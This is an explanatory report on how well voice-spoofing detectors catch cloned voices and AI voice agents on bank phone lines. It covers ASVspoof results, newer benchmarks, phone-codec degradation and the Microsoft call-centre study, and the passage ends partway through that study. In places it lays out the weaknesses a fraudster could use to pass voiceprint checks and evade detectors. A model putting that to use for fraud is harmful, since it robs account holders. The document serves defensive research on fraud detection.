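# Can voice-spoofing detection keep up with real-time AI voice agents on phone lines?

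## How synthetic voices and their detectors work on a phone line

Voice-spoofing detection is software that judges whether speech comes from a human or a machine. Interest in it comes largely from the telephone, where banks, government agencies and families have long taken a familiar voice as evidence of who is calling. For example, a bank might get a call in which a woman's voice gives a customer's name and asks to move that customer's savings to a new account. While the clerk talks with the caller, a program finds that the voice closely matches the customer's voiceprint, the numerical model of her voice that the bank stored when she enrolled. The caller may well be the customer, but the voice may also be a clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates her. A fraudster may be typing the clone's sentences, or they may come from a voice agent, an AI system that listens, decides what to say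 and speaks fast enough to hold a conversation. A voiceprint check wasn't designed to tell these cases apart and can't do so. The practical question is whether a spoof detector can, over a phone line, before the bank transfers the money.

### Speaker verification and spoof detection

Speaker verification tests whether the caller is the enrolled customer, while spoof detection tests whether the voice is human. Although the two are easy to confuse, a caller can pass one and fail the other. For example, a human impostor should pass spoof detection but fail speaker verification.

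| Caller | Right result in speaker verification | Right result in spoof detection |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Accept | Genuine |
| Someone else, in their own voice | Reject | Genuine |
| A clone of the customer's voice | Reject, though a good clone scores as a match | Synthetic |
| A voice agent with a stock voice | Reject | Synthetic |

A speaker verifier is a neural network that turns speech into a list of numbers, so that two recordings of the same person give similar lists. The software scores the similarity between the caller's list and the stored one, and accepts the caller if the score clears a threshold. *Alania-2* (2026), a paper on a Turkish text-to-speech system, describes a check of this kind. Anyone who wants a close copy of a voice must first read a random sentence aloud so that the software can confirm the voice is theirs. With the threshold at 0.45, the check rejected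 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of mismatched pairs. The test had only 13 speakers, and the impostors were other people talking, not synthetic voices.

A clone is a different kind of impostor, because developers of cloning software grade their work on speaker similarity. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) scores 18 open cloning models on similarity, among other measures. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) ranks a new cloning system against six rivals by similarity, as measured by three speaker-verification networks. Some cloning systems also use a verification network to capture the target's voice. So a developer who raises a clone's similarity score also improves its odds of passing a voiceprint check, even without intending fraud.

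Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how often cloned voices pass speaker verification. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person, and tested the clones on a verifier with a threshold strict enough to accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors. It accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. The clones' average similarity to their targets ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8. The verifier was a standard research model that the team trained, not a bank's product, and the audio did not pass through a phone line. Still, the result shows that a stricter threshold is a poor remedy, because clones and real customers score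 in much the same range and a threshold that excludes the clones also excludes many customers.

Some systems therefore use both tests, a combination researchers call spoofing-aware speaker verification. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) defines the goal as accepting only the enrolled speaker and rejecting both ordinary impostors and spoofs. The simplest design requires the caller to pass the verifier and the spoof detector separately, but this increases the number of real customers rejected. If the verifier rejects 0.5% of them and the spoof detector 1%, as many as 1.5% fail at least one test. The alternative is to merge the two scores before deciding, so that a caller who would barely pass each test can still be rejected. In *Investigating the Potential of Multi-Stage Score Fusion in Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, Kurnaz, Kinnunen and Hanilçi (2025) merged the scores in stages and cut the error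 by 24% relative to the baseline system of a 2022 research competition. Other groups train one network to do both jobs. None of these designs helps much if the spoof detector is weak, which is why most of the evidence concerns that component.

### How machines produce speech

Text-to-speech software turns written words into sound in roughly two steps. A generator predicts a coarse description of the speech, such as a spectrogram (a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time) or a string of compact audio codes. A decoder then expands the description into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. To clone a voice, the user also supplies a recording of it for the generator to imitate.

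Jin and colleagues sort current cloning models into three families. Some predict audio codes one after another, as a language model predicts words. Diffusion and flow models work on a whole stretch of speech at once, typically by refining random noise. Hybrids plan with a language model and produce the sound with diffusion or flow. A few seconds of reference audio are enough for a recognisable clone. In their tests, similarity rose steeply until the reference reached about 8 to 12 seconds, then levelled off for most models. The system in *Alania-2* sends out speech in steps of 0.16 seconds while it is still generating the rest, so the listener doesn't have to wait for a finished recording.

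Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. A person talks, and the software keeps the words but replaces the voice with the target's. On a phone call, a live person therefore still listens, answers and hesitates, and only the sound of the voice is artificial.

A voice agent replaces the human speaker with software. According to *DuplexCascade* (2026), most deployed voice systems are cascades: speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech reads it out. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* lists this chained design beside two others: a single model that takes in audio and answers in audio, and a "full-duplex" model that can listen and speak at the same time while a separate system does the reasoning. The hard part is replying as quickly as a person, since the most common gap between speakers in human conversation is under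 0.2 seconds. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues measured median waits of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds for a substantive answer from three agents. They used audio in telephone format but did not send it over the telephone network.

Whether a language model or a fraudster at a keyboard wrote the words makes little difference to a spoof detector that analyses only sound, because a cascade ends in an ordinary text-to-speech stage that leaves the same kinds of traces either way. However, a voice agent lets one person run more calls at once and gives the detector less time.

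### What traces a detector relies on

Some of the traces are by-products of the decoder's arithmetic. A decoder has to expand a description with relatively few values per second into audio with tens of thousands of samples per second. It does this by repeating the same operation at regular intervals, which can leave a faint tone in the audio. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, calculated where such tones should fall. CosyVoice2, an open text-to-speech system, produces 24,000 samples per second in steps of four samples, so a tone can appear at 24,000 / 4 = 6,000 Hz. A ripple at 2,000 Hz inside the decoder can add another at 2 × 6,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 Hz. Liu and Liu found narrow peaks near both frequencies in 200 recordings from the system.

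Other traces depend on how well the generator imitates the human vocal tract. The first formant is the tract's lowest resonance, and it shifts as the mouth opens and closes. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) compared genuine and synthetic speech from a 2019 research collection. The first formant averaged 666 Hz in the genuine clips and 553 Hz in the synthetic ones, where it also varied less. Newer generators may not leave the same gap.

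For older detectors, engineers pick such features by hand and feed them to a fairly simple classifier. Most current detectors instead use features learned by a large pretrained speech model. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (Ge, Wang and Yamagishi, 2026) describes the standard design. An encoder pretrained on a huge stock of recordings converts the sound into a sequence of number lists, the software averages them, and a small final layer turns the average into a probability of "real" or "fake". Engineers then train the system on labelled examples of both. XLS-R, a popular encoder, learned from 436,000 hours of speech in many languages.

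The gain is large when detectors are tested on the kind of speech they were trained on. Hong and colleagues trained and tested several detectors on speech from the same three cloning systems. A classic detector with hand-chosen features had an error rate of 12.4%, while one built on the speech model XLS-R had 0.83%. The drawback is that what detectors built on such models exploit remains an open problem, according to *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026). Much smaller detectors can also do well. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, a Microsoft study, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) built a detector with 3.6 million parameters that uses a plain spectrogram. With good training data, it stayed competitive in most conditions with rivals of about 317 million parameters.

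### What a phone call does to sound

Most research detectors are trained on clean audio files, but the speech a bank receives has been distorted at every stage of its route to the call centre. Delgado and colleagues describe that route. The fraudster's software generates the speech, and the fraudster either injects it electronically into the call or plays it through a loudspeaker near the phone. The network then carries it to the call centre, which receives it in the middle of a conversation.

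The most basic distortion is the narrow frequency band. Digital audio can hold only frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Landlines and the older mobile standard GSM sample 8,000 times a second, so they carry nothing above 4,000 Hz. Traditional lines also weaken sound below about 300 Hz. Newer "wideband" calls sample 16,000 times a second and carry up to 8,000 Hz. An ordinary landline therefore removes both CosyVoice2 peaks, while a wideband call keeps the one at 6,000 Hz and loses the one at 10,000 Hz. Liu and Liu did not test phone audio, but these losses follow from the sampling rates.

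In *SONAR*, Hidekel, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) found another high-frequency trace of synthetic speech. In genuine speech, the energy between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz rises and falls with the energy below 4,000 Hz, but this link is weak or absent in synthetic speech. Their detector uses this difference. Its accuracy fell steadily as they cut the sampling rate from 16,000 Hz to 4,000 Hz, which is lower than a phone line's rate. Further training on audio with the same narrow band recovered most of the lost accuracy.

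Some traces of synthesis lie at lower frequencies. Ge and colleagues removed one frequency band at a time and measured the effect on detection of fake speech mixed with background sounds. The XLS-R detector's error rose most, from 21% to 33%, when they removed everything below 800 Hz. For a detector built on Whisper, a speech-recognition model, error rose most when they removed the band between 7,200 and 8,000 Hz, which a landline never carries. Two detectors with similar scores on clean audio may therefore perform quite differently on the phone.

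The phone system then compresses the speech with a codec. Codecs discard detail that listeners won't miss, but detectors may rely on that detail. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that one detector's error rate on a standard test set was 0.34% on the original files, 0.38% after light compression and 7.97% after the heaviest ordinary compression setting. Telephone codecs distort some features of speech more than the codecs used for music and video files do. Sukhdeve and colleagues found that MP3 and AAC narrowed the gap between genuine and synthetic speech by 1% to 10% on most formant measures, while G.711, the landline codec, narrowed it by 13% to 51%. Part of that loss comes from the phone line's narrow frequency band, since resampling to 8,000 samples per second without a codec also shifted the measurements.

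Compression can also add traces. Many speech generators now use the decoder of a neural codec, a compressor built from a neural network, so similar codec marks appear in synthetic speech and in genuine speech compressed with a neural codec. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) treats this overlap as a source of confusion for detectors. A detector that learns to equate codec marks with fakery may flag a real customer on a compressed line.

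Packet loss and noise suppression can in principle cause similar problems. Internet calls travel in packets that typically hold about 20 milliseconds of sound. When some go missing, the receiving equipment fills the gap by extending the preceding sound, so a genuine call can contain short stretches that no human uttered. Noise suppression in a handset estimates which part of the signal is speech and turns down the rest, which may also remove faint traces of a synthesizer. Any noise that gets through can also hurt detection. When Hong and colleagues added background noise at a tenth of the power of the speech, their best detector's error rose from 0.83% to 16.2%; after training that included noisy examples, it was 2.6%. Training on realistic audio evidently helps a great deal, but only tests over actual calls can show how much accuracy remains.

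### Measuring the errors

A spoof detector produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the bank treats a voice as synthetic. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine speech that the detector wrongly flags, and the missed detection rate is the share of synthetic speech that it lets through. In an invented example, a detector scores 100 genuine and 100 synthetic clips from 0 to 100.

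| Threshold | Genuine clips flagged | Synthetic clips let through | False alarm rate | Missed detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 8 | 8% | 8% |
| 80 | 1 | 35 | 1% | 35% |

At a threshold of 50, the two error rates are both 8%, which is the detector's equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a detector's performance in one number that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

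A bank would be unlikely to run its phone line at that setting, because an 8% false alarm rate means flagging eight in every hundred genuine callers as suspected machines. Fraud is so rare that false alarms can outnumber real catches even at much lower rates. The bank therefore decides what share of genuine callers it is willing to flag wrongly, say 1%, and then needs to know what share of clones still get in. For the invented detector, that share is 35%, which can't be worked out from the EER.

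The same thing happens with real detectors. Delgado and colleagues, who consider the missed detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate more meaningful than the EER, tested one detector on two public collections and got nearly equal EERs, 6.4% and 6.9%. At a 1% false alarm rate, however, it missed 14.3% of the synthetic speech in one collection and 28.0% in the other. On a third collection, extra training data lowered the EER from 8.2% to 5.5% but raised the missed detection rate from 46.7% to 48.4%. A bank choosing by EER would therefore have picked the version that missed slightly more synthetic speech at that false alarm rate.

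Researchers find the EER threshold after a test, using the correct answers, but a bank has to set its threshold in advance. ASVspoof, the main series of public competitions in spoof detection, addressed this in its 2024 edition with a weighted cost. *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) gives the formula as 1.9 × false alarm rate + missed detection rate, which assumes that 5% of speech is synthetic and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a real speaker. (The competition papers swap the names, using "miss" for a rejected human and "false alarm" for an accepted fake.) The invented detector has a cost of 0.23 at a threshold of 50 and 0.37 at 80, so the lower threshold is better under the competition's weights, but a bank that sees far less than 5% fraud would weight false alarms more heavily. A detector that accepts every clip has a cost of exactly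 1. *ASVspoof 5* (2024) reports that the top entries had encouraging scores at the best threshold in hindsight, but at the threshold fixed in advance their cost was close or equal to 1.0.

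## Benchmark results across generations of speech synthesis

The longest public record of spoof detection comes from the ASVspoof competitions. In each round, the organisers give teams a set of genuine and synthetic recordings for training, then ask them to score a second, unlabelled set. The second set includes speech from synthesizers that are not in the training data, because a fraudster can use software that a detector's developers have never seen. The organisers call each synthesizer, or each variant of one, an attack. The 2015, 2019, 2021 and 2024 rounds tested synthetic speech, while the 2017 round covered only replayed recordings of real people. Pretrained speech models have since replaced most of the detectors that did well in the early rounds, and newer synthesizers have replaced most of the attacks used in these four rounds.

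### Four rounds of ASVspoof

The 2015 attacks were simple by today's standards. *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) describes seven voice-conversion methods and three text-to-speech systems. Eight of the ten used the same vocoder to generate sound, and five of the ten appeared in the training data. The best of 16 teams had an average equal error rate (EER) of 1.21%, and the mean across teams was 6.3%. The better teams made almost no errors on familiar attacks, where the lowest error rate was 0.003%. But the team with that score had an error rate of 5.23% on the five unfamiliar attacks, more than twice the overall winner's 2.01%. On one of these, the open-source text-to-speech system MaryTTS, error rates approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

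By 2019, much of speech synthesis used neural networks. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a test with 13 attacks, 11 of them absent from the training data. The best of 48 teams reached an EER of 0.22%, against 8.09% and 9.57% for the organisers' two baseline detectors. But the runner-up had 1.86%, and many entries fell between 5% and 10%. The winner did far better with a combination of detectors than with its best single one. The recordings were also unusually uniform, because all the genuine speech for training and testing came from one collection of about 100 people recorded in an anechoic chamber.

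The 2021 round had three tracks, and teams had to train on the clean 2019 recordings for all of them. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses the results. For the "logical access" track, the organisers sent the 2019 attacks over real telephone systems, including internet calls from France to Italy and Singapore and mobile calls over the public network in Spain. The best entries performed well, with detection costs close to the minimum possible given the errors of the organisers' own speaker verifier. Attacks were harder to detect in narrowband calls than in wideband ones, and hardest in calls that used GSM compression or went through the public network. For one voice-conversion attack, the median detection cost of the ten best entries rose from about 0.4 on clean audio to more than 0.8 over the public network, on a scale where 1 means the detector is useless.

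The "physical access" track used replays of human speech, not synthetic speech. In 2019 the best entry had an error rate of 0.39% on replays in simulated rooms. In 2021 the organisers replayed speech through loudspeakers in nine real rooms, and every entry fell well short of a perfect score.

The biggest surprise came in the "deepfake" track, which covered more than 100 synthesis systems, with the audio compressed as it would be on social media. During the practice phase, 23 of 33 entries had error rates below 10%, and the best was below 1%. On the full test set, the lowest error rate was 15.63%, compared with 22.38% for the best baseline. In their first overview, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the organisers still called the round's results "extremely encouraging", given that teams had no training data to match the test.

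The breakdown by Liu and colleagues indicates that the winning detector failed mostly by mistaking unfamiliar real speech for fakes, rather than by missing the output of new synthesizers. The full test set included recordings from two extra collections, from voice-conversion contests held in 2018 and 2020. When the analysts compared all the fakes with genuine speech from the familiar 2019 collection, the winner's error rate was only 0.55%. The rate was 23.4% with genuine speech from the 2018 contest and 17.0% with genuine speech from the 2020 contest. The detector may not have recognised the new fakes as synthetic either, since a detector that treats every unfamiliar recording as suspect would also catch them. A bank using a detector that failed this way would get many false alarms.

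In 2024 the organisers made both the genuine and the spoofed speech harder to classify. *ASVspoof 5* drew its genuine speech from recordings that more than 4,000 people had made of themselves on many kinds of equipment. None of the 16 attacks in the test appeared in the training data. Six were text-to-speech, three were voice conversion, and seven added a filter designed to mislead a detector or a speaker verifier. The contributors also tuned their synthesizers against stand-in detectors. The two baselines, RawNet2 and AASIST, had been strong in earlier rounds but now had error rates of 36.04% and 29.12%. The best team using only the competition's data reached 8.61%, and the best using outside data and pretrained speech models reached 2.59%.

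| Round | Synthesis | Attacks in the test | Best EER | Baseline EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Mostly one signal-processing vocoder | 10, of which 5 new | 1.21% | None reported |
| 2019, logical access | Neural and older methods, clean audio | 13, of which 11 new | 0.22% | 8.09% and 9.57% |
| 2021, deepfake | Neural and older methods, compressed audio | More than 100, most of them new | 15.63% | 22.38% (best of four) |
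| 2024 | Mostly neural, some with misleading filters | 16, all new | 8.61%, or 2.59% with outside data | 29.12% and 36.04% |

### Silence, In-the-Wild and Deepfake-Eval-2024

Some of the detectors' success on the 2019 data may have come from silences rather than voices. The genuine clips had long silences at the start and end. Voice conversion preserves the silences in its source recording, but the text-to-speech systems left them out, so a detector could spot many fakes from the length of the silence alone. To find out how much the 2021 entries relied on this, Liu and colleagues included a hidden subset of test clips with everything but speech removed. The ten best entries did substantially worse on these clips, especially on text-to-speech. Removing the non-speech also worsened results on replayed speech, even though a replay has silences of the same length as the original, which suggests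 that the detectors were also using the background sound between words.

Silence is of little use as a cue on the phone, because a fraudster can easily trim it and the length of pauses in a live call depends on the conversation. *ASVspoof 5* removed the silence from the ends of its test clips.

In 2022, Nicolas Müller and colleagues introduced In-the-Wild, a collection of about 32,000 genuine and fake clips of celebrities and other public figures. The fakes were not made to test detectors, and the collection does not specify which software produced them. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports the original finding that detectors with 99% accuracy on ASVspoof had EERs above 50% on data from elsewhere. *AUDETER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists In-the-Wild error rates of 43.0% for AASIST and 37.8% for RawNet2.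 Two later detectors built on the pretrained model XLS-R had much lower error rates, 10.5% and 7.5%, although they too were trained on ASVspoof data.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 repeated the exercise with newer fakes. Singh and colleagues describe a collection of 56.5 hours of audio, along with video and images, that people encountered on social media or submitted to detection services in 2024. The whole collection spans 52 languages. Audio detectors lost about half of their AUC compared with earlier benchmarks. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that started near 1 and lost half would be guessing. This was the closest public test to what people encountered that year, but the detectors were open research models rather than products, and the fakes came from public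 media, not phone fraud.

### Detectors against recent synthesizers

In-the-Wild no longer separates the best detectors, and neither it nor Deepfake-Eval-2024 includes the text-to-speech models that followed. Singh and colleagues therefore generated 4,000 clips with each of three recent systems, reading out lines of everyday dialogue. Dia2 is built for live conversation and starts to speak after it has received the first few words of a sentence. Maya1 adapts a language model to predict audio codes and can laugh, sigh or whisper on request. MeloTTS is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. The researchers tested three published detector designs, one based on the speech-recognition model Whisper and two on XLS-R, and obtained these EERs:

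| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with MesoNet | 27.2% | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| XLS-R with layer selection | 7.1% | 17.6% | 27.1% |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 9.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% |

No detector was best in every test. The Whisper detector did worst on Maya1 and best on MeloTTS. Both XLS-R detectors did worst on MeloTTS and best on the system designed for live conversation, so fast synthesis does not necessarily make speech harder to detect. However, the detectors had complete clips, which a bank does not have in the middle of a call. Results were much worse at strict settings. With the threshold set to let through only 1% of the fakes, the XLS-R detector with layer selection flagged 16% of genuine speech in the Dia2 test and 85% in the MeloTTS test.

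Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI, which sells detection software, and they report that its own detector beat all three published designs. The only metric they give for it is an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clips that are fake with the share of fakes that the detector flags. The score was above 0.98 for every synthesizer, but without an EER, a false alarm rate or an outside test, it is weak evidence of the detector's performance. The results for the published designs are more useful, although the company also has an interest in showing that rival methods fail.

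In all such comparisons, a new synthesizer usually comes with new speakers and recording conditions, which makes the synthesizer's own effect hard to isolate. In *TWINSHIFT*, Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects. In a pilot study, they trained four detectors on fakes from one synthesizer, F5-TTS, and then changed the speakers, the synthesizer or both. All the genuine speech came from the same collection.

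| Test condition | Average EER |
|---|---|
| Same synthesizer, same speakers | 1.0% |
| Same synthesizer, new speakers | 5.2% |
| New synthesizer (HierSpeech++), same speakers | 39.6% |
| New synthesizer, new speakers | 54.8% |

An error rate above 50% means the detectors tended to rate the fakes as more human than the real speech. The change of synthesizer caused most of the increase in errors, but new speakers added considerably more.

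The full benchmark has six sets of recordings, each with its own synthesizer and speakers. Detectors trained on MeloTTS had error rates of 1% to 4% on ParlerTTS and at most 7% on ElevenLabs, a commercial system. Their error rates were 33% to 50% on F5-TTS, 42% to 51% on HierSpeech++, and 75% to 84% on OZSpeech. The MeloTTS, ParlerTTS and ElevenLabs sets take their genuine speech from the same two collections, while the other three use different ones. Some of the gap could therefore come from unfamiliar genuine speech rather than the synthesizers, as in the 2021 deepfake track. Detectors trained on OZSpeech, whose fakes are more convincing, had error rates of at least 50% on every other set. None of the four detectors builds on a pretrained speech model, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current designs.

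AUDETER is a much larger collection, with 3 million synthetic clips from 11 text-to-speech systems and 10 vocoders. Wang and colleagues made a matching fake of each genuine recording with every system, so they could vary one factor at a time. The XLS-R detector with layer selection had an error rate of 7.5% on In-the-Wild but averaged 35.8% on AUDETER. Even detectors trained on a synthesizer's output could fail when the genuine speech changed. In one experiment, the team trained detectors on crowdsourced recordings and the output of a single text-to-speech system, then measured the average error rate across all the text-to-speech systems.

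| Synthesizer in training | Crowdsourced speech | Speech from the US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Fish-Speech | 9.7% | 51.0% |
| SparkTTS | 10.0% | 48.2% |
| VITS | 11.1% | 45.5% |
| F5-TTS | 15.5% | 66.0% |
| XTTS | 17.8% | 66.9% |

The five detectors generalized reasonably well to other text-to-speech systems when the genuine speech was of a familiar kind. When it was not, they performed close to chance or worse.

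*AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) tested one detector, XLS-R with AASIST, on 31 existing datasets. The detector was trained on ASVspoof 2019, and its threshold stayed fixed, as it would have to at a bank. Accuracy, the share of clips labelled correctly, was above 90% on the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof data. On two datasets of fakes from diffusion and related methods, it was 96% on one and 42% on the other. It was 26% on Japanese speech and near chance on SpoofCeleb, which uses celebrity speech from outside the studio.

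In the same tests, the detector labelled 82% of genuine recordings as fake after speech-enhancement software had cleaned them up. It also correctly classified only 8.7% of the recordings in a collection of replayed genuine speech. Both errors matter for phone calls, though the enhancement programs were research systems that partly regenerate the sound, so the noise suppression in an ordinary handset may do less harm.

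### The coverage debt argument

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) argues that failures of this kind are inherent in the problem. A detector has to work for every combination of device, surroundings, codec, audio processing, speaking style, language, accent and synthesizer. If each combination needs a minimum number of training clips, the total is that minimum multiplied by the number of options for each factor. For example, with ten options for each of the eight factors and 100 clips per combination, a developer would need 100 × 10⁸, or 10 billion, clips. One more codec would add another billion. The requirement grows multiplicatively, faster than developers can add data, and the paper calls the widening gap "coverage debt".

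The debt is hard to eliminate for three further reasons. Some combinations are rare or private, and Berisha and colleagues give bank calls as an example. Others do not exist until someone releases a new codec or synthesizer. A fraudster can also look for combinations missing from the training data, so a detector's security depends on its worst case, not its average. Berisha and colleagues think other speech software avoids the problem because it relies on stable features of human speech. A speech recogniser, for example, can learn what a vowel sounds like and apply that on any line. A spoof detector instead relies on small differences between real and synthetic speech, which vary between synthesizers and shrink as synthesis improves.

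To support the argument, the authors reanalysed results from an earlier study, which had tested a strong XLS-R detector on nine collections of genuine speech and more than 160 sets of fakes released between 2019 and 2024. The detector's error rates were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024. It also did worse on meetings, interviews and social media clips than on read speech, which is a concern for call centres because their calls are conversations.

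The evidence is less clear than the theory. The release year of a set of fakes may be a proxy for other differences, since the later collections also differ in what they count as fake. One of the sources, CodecFake, includes real speech that has only been passed through a neural codec, according to Zhu and colleagues. Berisha and colleagues also cite the jump in error in the 2021 deepfake track as an example of a detector failing on new attacks, codecs and conditions. But the breakdown of that track showed that unfamiliar genuine speech accounted for most of the increase. That still fits the theory, which includes recording conditions among its factors, but it weakens the case that newer synthesizers caused the increase.

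The paper also argues that real and synthetic speech will increasingly overlap, so no detector can ever be free of errors. That is probably true, but it is compatible with a minimum error rate of either 0.1% or 20%, and those would have very different consequences for a bank.

### What pretrained models and broader data can do

The multiplication assumes that a detector learns little about one combination from the others. There is good evidence that pretrained models learn more than that. In the 2024 competition, nine identified teams entered both the contest restricted to official data and the open contest, where they used pretrained speech models. According to the results in *ASVspoof 5*, all nine at least halved their error rates on the same 16 unfamiliar attacks, and one went from 26.2% to 3.4%. Two other teams entered both contests without pretrained models, and their error rates did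 not change. The open contest also allowed extra training data, which may explain some of the gains, but such consistent gains are unlikely to be luck.

A pretrained model can help even when the training data is old. In *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge*, Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) used ASVspoof 2019 data to train a simple classifier on the output of an unchanged pretrained model, XLS-R, then tested it on six other datasets. The best version had an average error rate of 8.4%, ranging from 3.4% on WaveFake to 17.2% on TIMIT-TTS, compared with 0.8% on ASVspoof 2019. It used only the first seven of XLS-R's 24 layers; with all 24, the average was 16.9%. The researchers chose this cutoff using the test results, which biases the 8.4% downward. Most of the fakes also came from older synthesizers.

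More varied training data also helps, but how much depends on the detector. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on five text-to-speech systems and five vocoders from AUDETER, then tested them on the remaining systems and on genuine speech from audiobooks, a source not included in the training data. The XLS-R detector with layer selection had an error rate of 1.8%, compared with 22.0% for the published version. RawNet2, which doesn't use a pretrained model, improved only from 33.2% to 28.4%.

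Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and tested the detectors on In-the-Wild. With all 21 synthesizers and two sources of genuine speech, two XLS-R detectors had error rates of 4.2% and 5.1%. Cutting the synthesizers to ten raised these only to 5.2% and 5.5%, but cutting the genuine speech to a single source raised them to 12.1% and 23.7%. In this experiment, adding a second source of genuine speech reduced errors more than adding 11 synthesizers. That is encouraging for banks, which have plenty of genuine calls but can't collect fakes from software that doesn't exist yet. Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that models trained without noise often mistook noisy genuine speech for noisy fakes. Retraining on noisy examples cut the EER by about 10 to 15 percentage points when the noise was loud.

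However, broader training data can also make a detector worse at spotting some fakes. After full training on AUDETER, the error rate of the XLS-R detector with layer selection fell from 7.5% to 1.9% on In-the-Wild but rose from 7.5% to 22.8% on DFADD, a collection of diffusion and flow-based fakes. Wang and colleagues blame synthesizers with unusually strong fingerprints, particularly SparkTTS and BigVGAN, because a detector can learn those marks at the expense of more general ones. When they trained another XLS-R detector without these two at first and added them later, its error rate fell from 27.7% to 6.3% on DFADD and rose from 2.0% to 2.3% on In-the-Wild. The In-the-Wild figures are the best from the team's training runs, so a developer who had to choose a version without seeing the test answers might get worse results.

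A detector can do well on most unfamiliar synthesizers and still fail badly on one. Its developers may not know which one until they test it, and a fraudster needs only one that works. A weaker form of the coverage debt argument therefore still holds, but the strong form, in which every combination needs its own data, looks wrong.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The gap between detectors and new synthesizers looks roughly steady. Detectors have clearly improved on any given set of fakes. On In-the-Wild, error rates have fallen from around 40% for older designs to about 2% for the best current ones. But published detectors still had error rates of 7% to 36% on the three text-to-speech models in the 2026 study by Singh and colleagues, and developers generally retrain detectors after a new synthesizer is out. Berisha and colleagues followed one unchanged detector, so the rise they found for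 2024 shows how fast a detector becomes outdated without updates. It does not prove that the gap is growing. None of these studies measures how many months developers need to catch up with a new synthesizer.

The best score from each year does not show whether detection has kept up with speech synthesis. The winning ASVspoof error rates were 1.21% in 2015, 0.22% in 2019, 15.63% in 2021 and either 8.61% or 2.59% in 2024, but these differences mostly reflect changes in the rules. The 2015 organisers averaged the error rates for each attack, while the 2019 organisers pooled all the attacks. The genuine speech went from studio recordings to crowdsourced ones, and the 2024 attackers could practise against detectors. RawNet2 has had error rates of 0.2% in the easiest condition of the TWINSHIFT pilot, 22.4% in the 2021 deepfake track, 36.0% in 2024 and 37.8% on In-the-Wild, depending on the training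 data and the test.

Even results on the same collection may not be comparable. Wang and colleagues measured an EER of 11.9% for XLS-R with AASIST on DFADD, but Zhu and colleagues found that a detector of the same design classified only 42% of DFADD clips correctly. The two teams may have used different versions, but an EER also assumes the ideal threshold for each collection, while Zhu and colleagues used one threshold for all of them. Measuring a trend would require a yearly test with the same kinds of genuine speech, the same training rules, a threshold fixed in advance, and only synthesizers released after the detectors' training ended.

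## Tests of detectors on audio sent through real calls

Most public benchmarks consist of audio files that never passed through a phone. One track of ASVspoof 2021 used real telephone lines, but its fakes came from the 2019 competition. Since 2025, several teams have sent newer synthetic speech through calls, or through software that imitates part of a call, to measure how much accuracy detectors lose. Most of them also tried to recover the lost accuracy by retraining the detector on speech with the same distortions.

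### The Microsoft call-centre study

The most realistic of these tests is the Microsoft study that Delgado and colleagues published in September 2025. They tried to reproduce every stage of telephone banking fraud, from the fraudster's speech software to the conversation with the clerk, and assembled four kinds of data for this.

| Data | Contents | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Public collections such as ASVspoof 5, plus voices cloned with five speech engines | About 1.7 million clips | Training and testing |
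| Presented | Some of the same clips after injection or playback into a phone call | About 70,000 clips | Training |
| Augmented | Human recordings, with and without a pass through neural vocoders and codecs | About 480,000 clips | Training |
| Real-world | Role-played calls to a call centre | 2,263 segments | Testing |

An automated rig produced the presented clips by calling a staged call centre from two models of smartphone. It either injected each clip into the call or played it through one of two loudspeakers in an ordinary room. The augmented data is an easier source of examples to produce, because passing a human recording through a neural vocoder or codec leaves some of the same traces found in a fake.

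For the real-world data, 80 people played customers and fraudsters in calls with call-centre agents. They had scripts but otherwise improvised, and they chose their own text-to-speech tools. The calls involved 10 speech engines, at least 16 types of phone and five types of loudspeaker, in several parts of the world. The team cut the calls into segments with 20 seconds of speech each, of which 1,143 were genuine, 295 injected and 825 played back. It used none of them for training or development.

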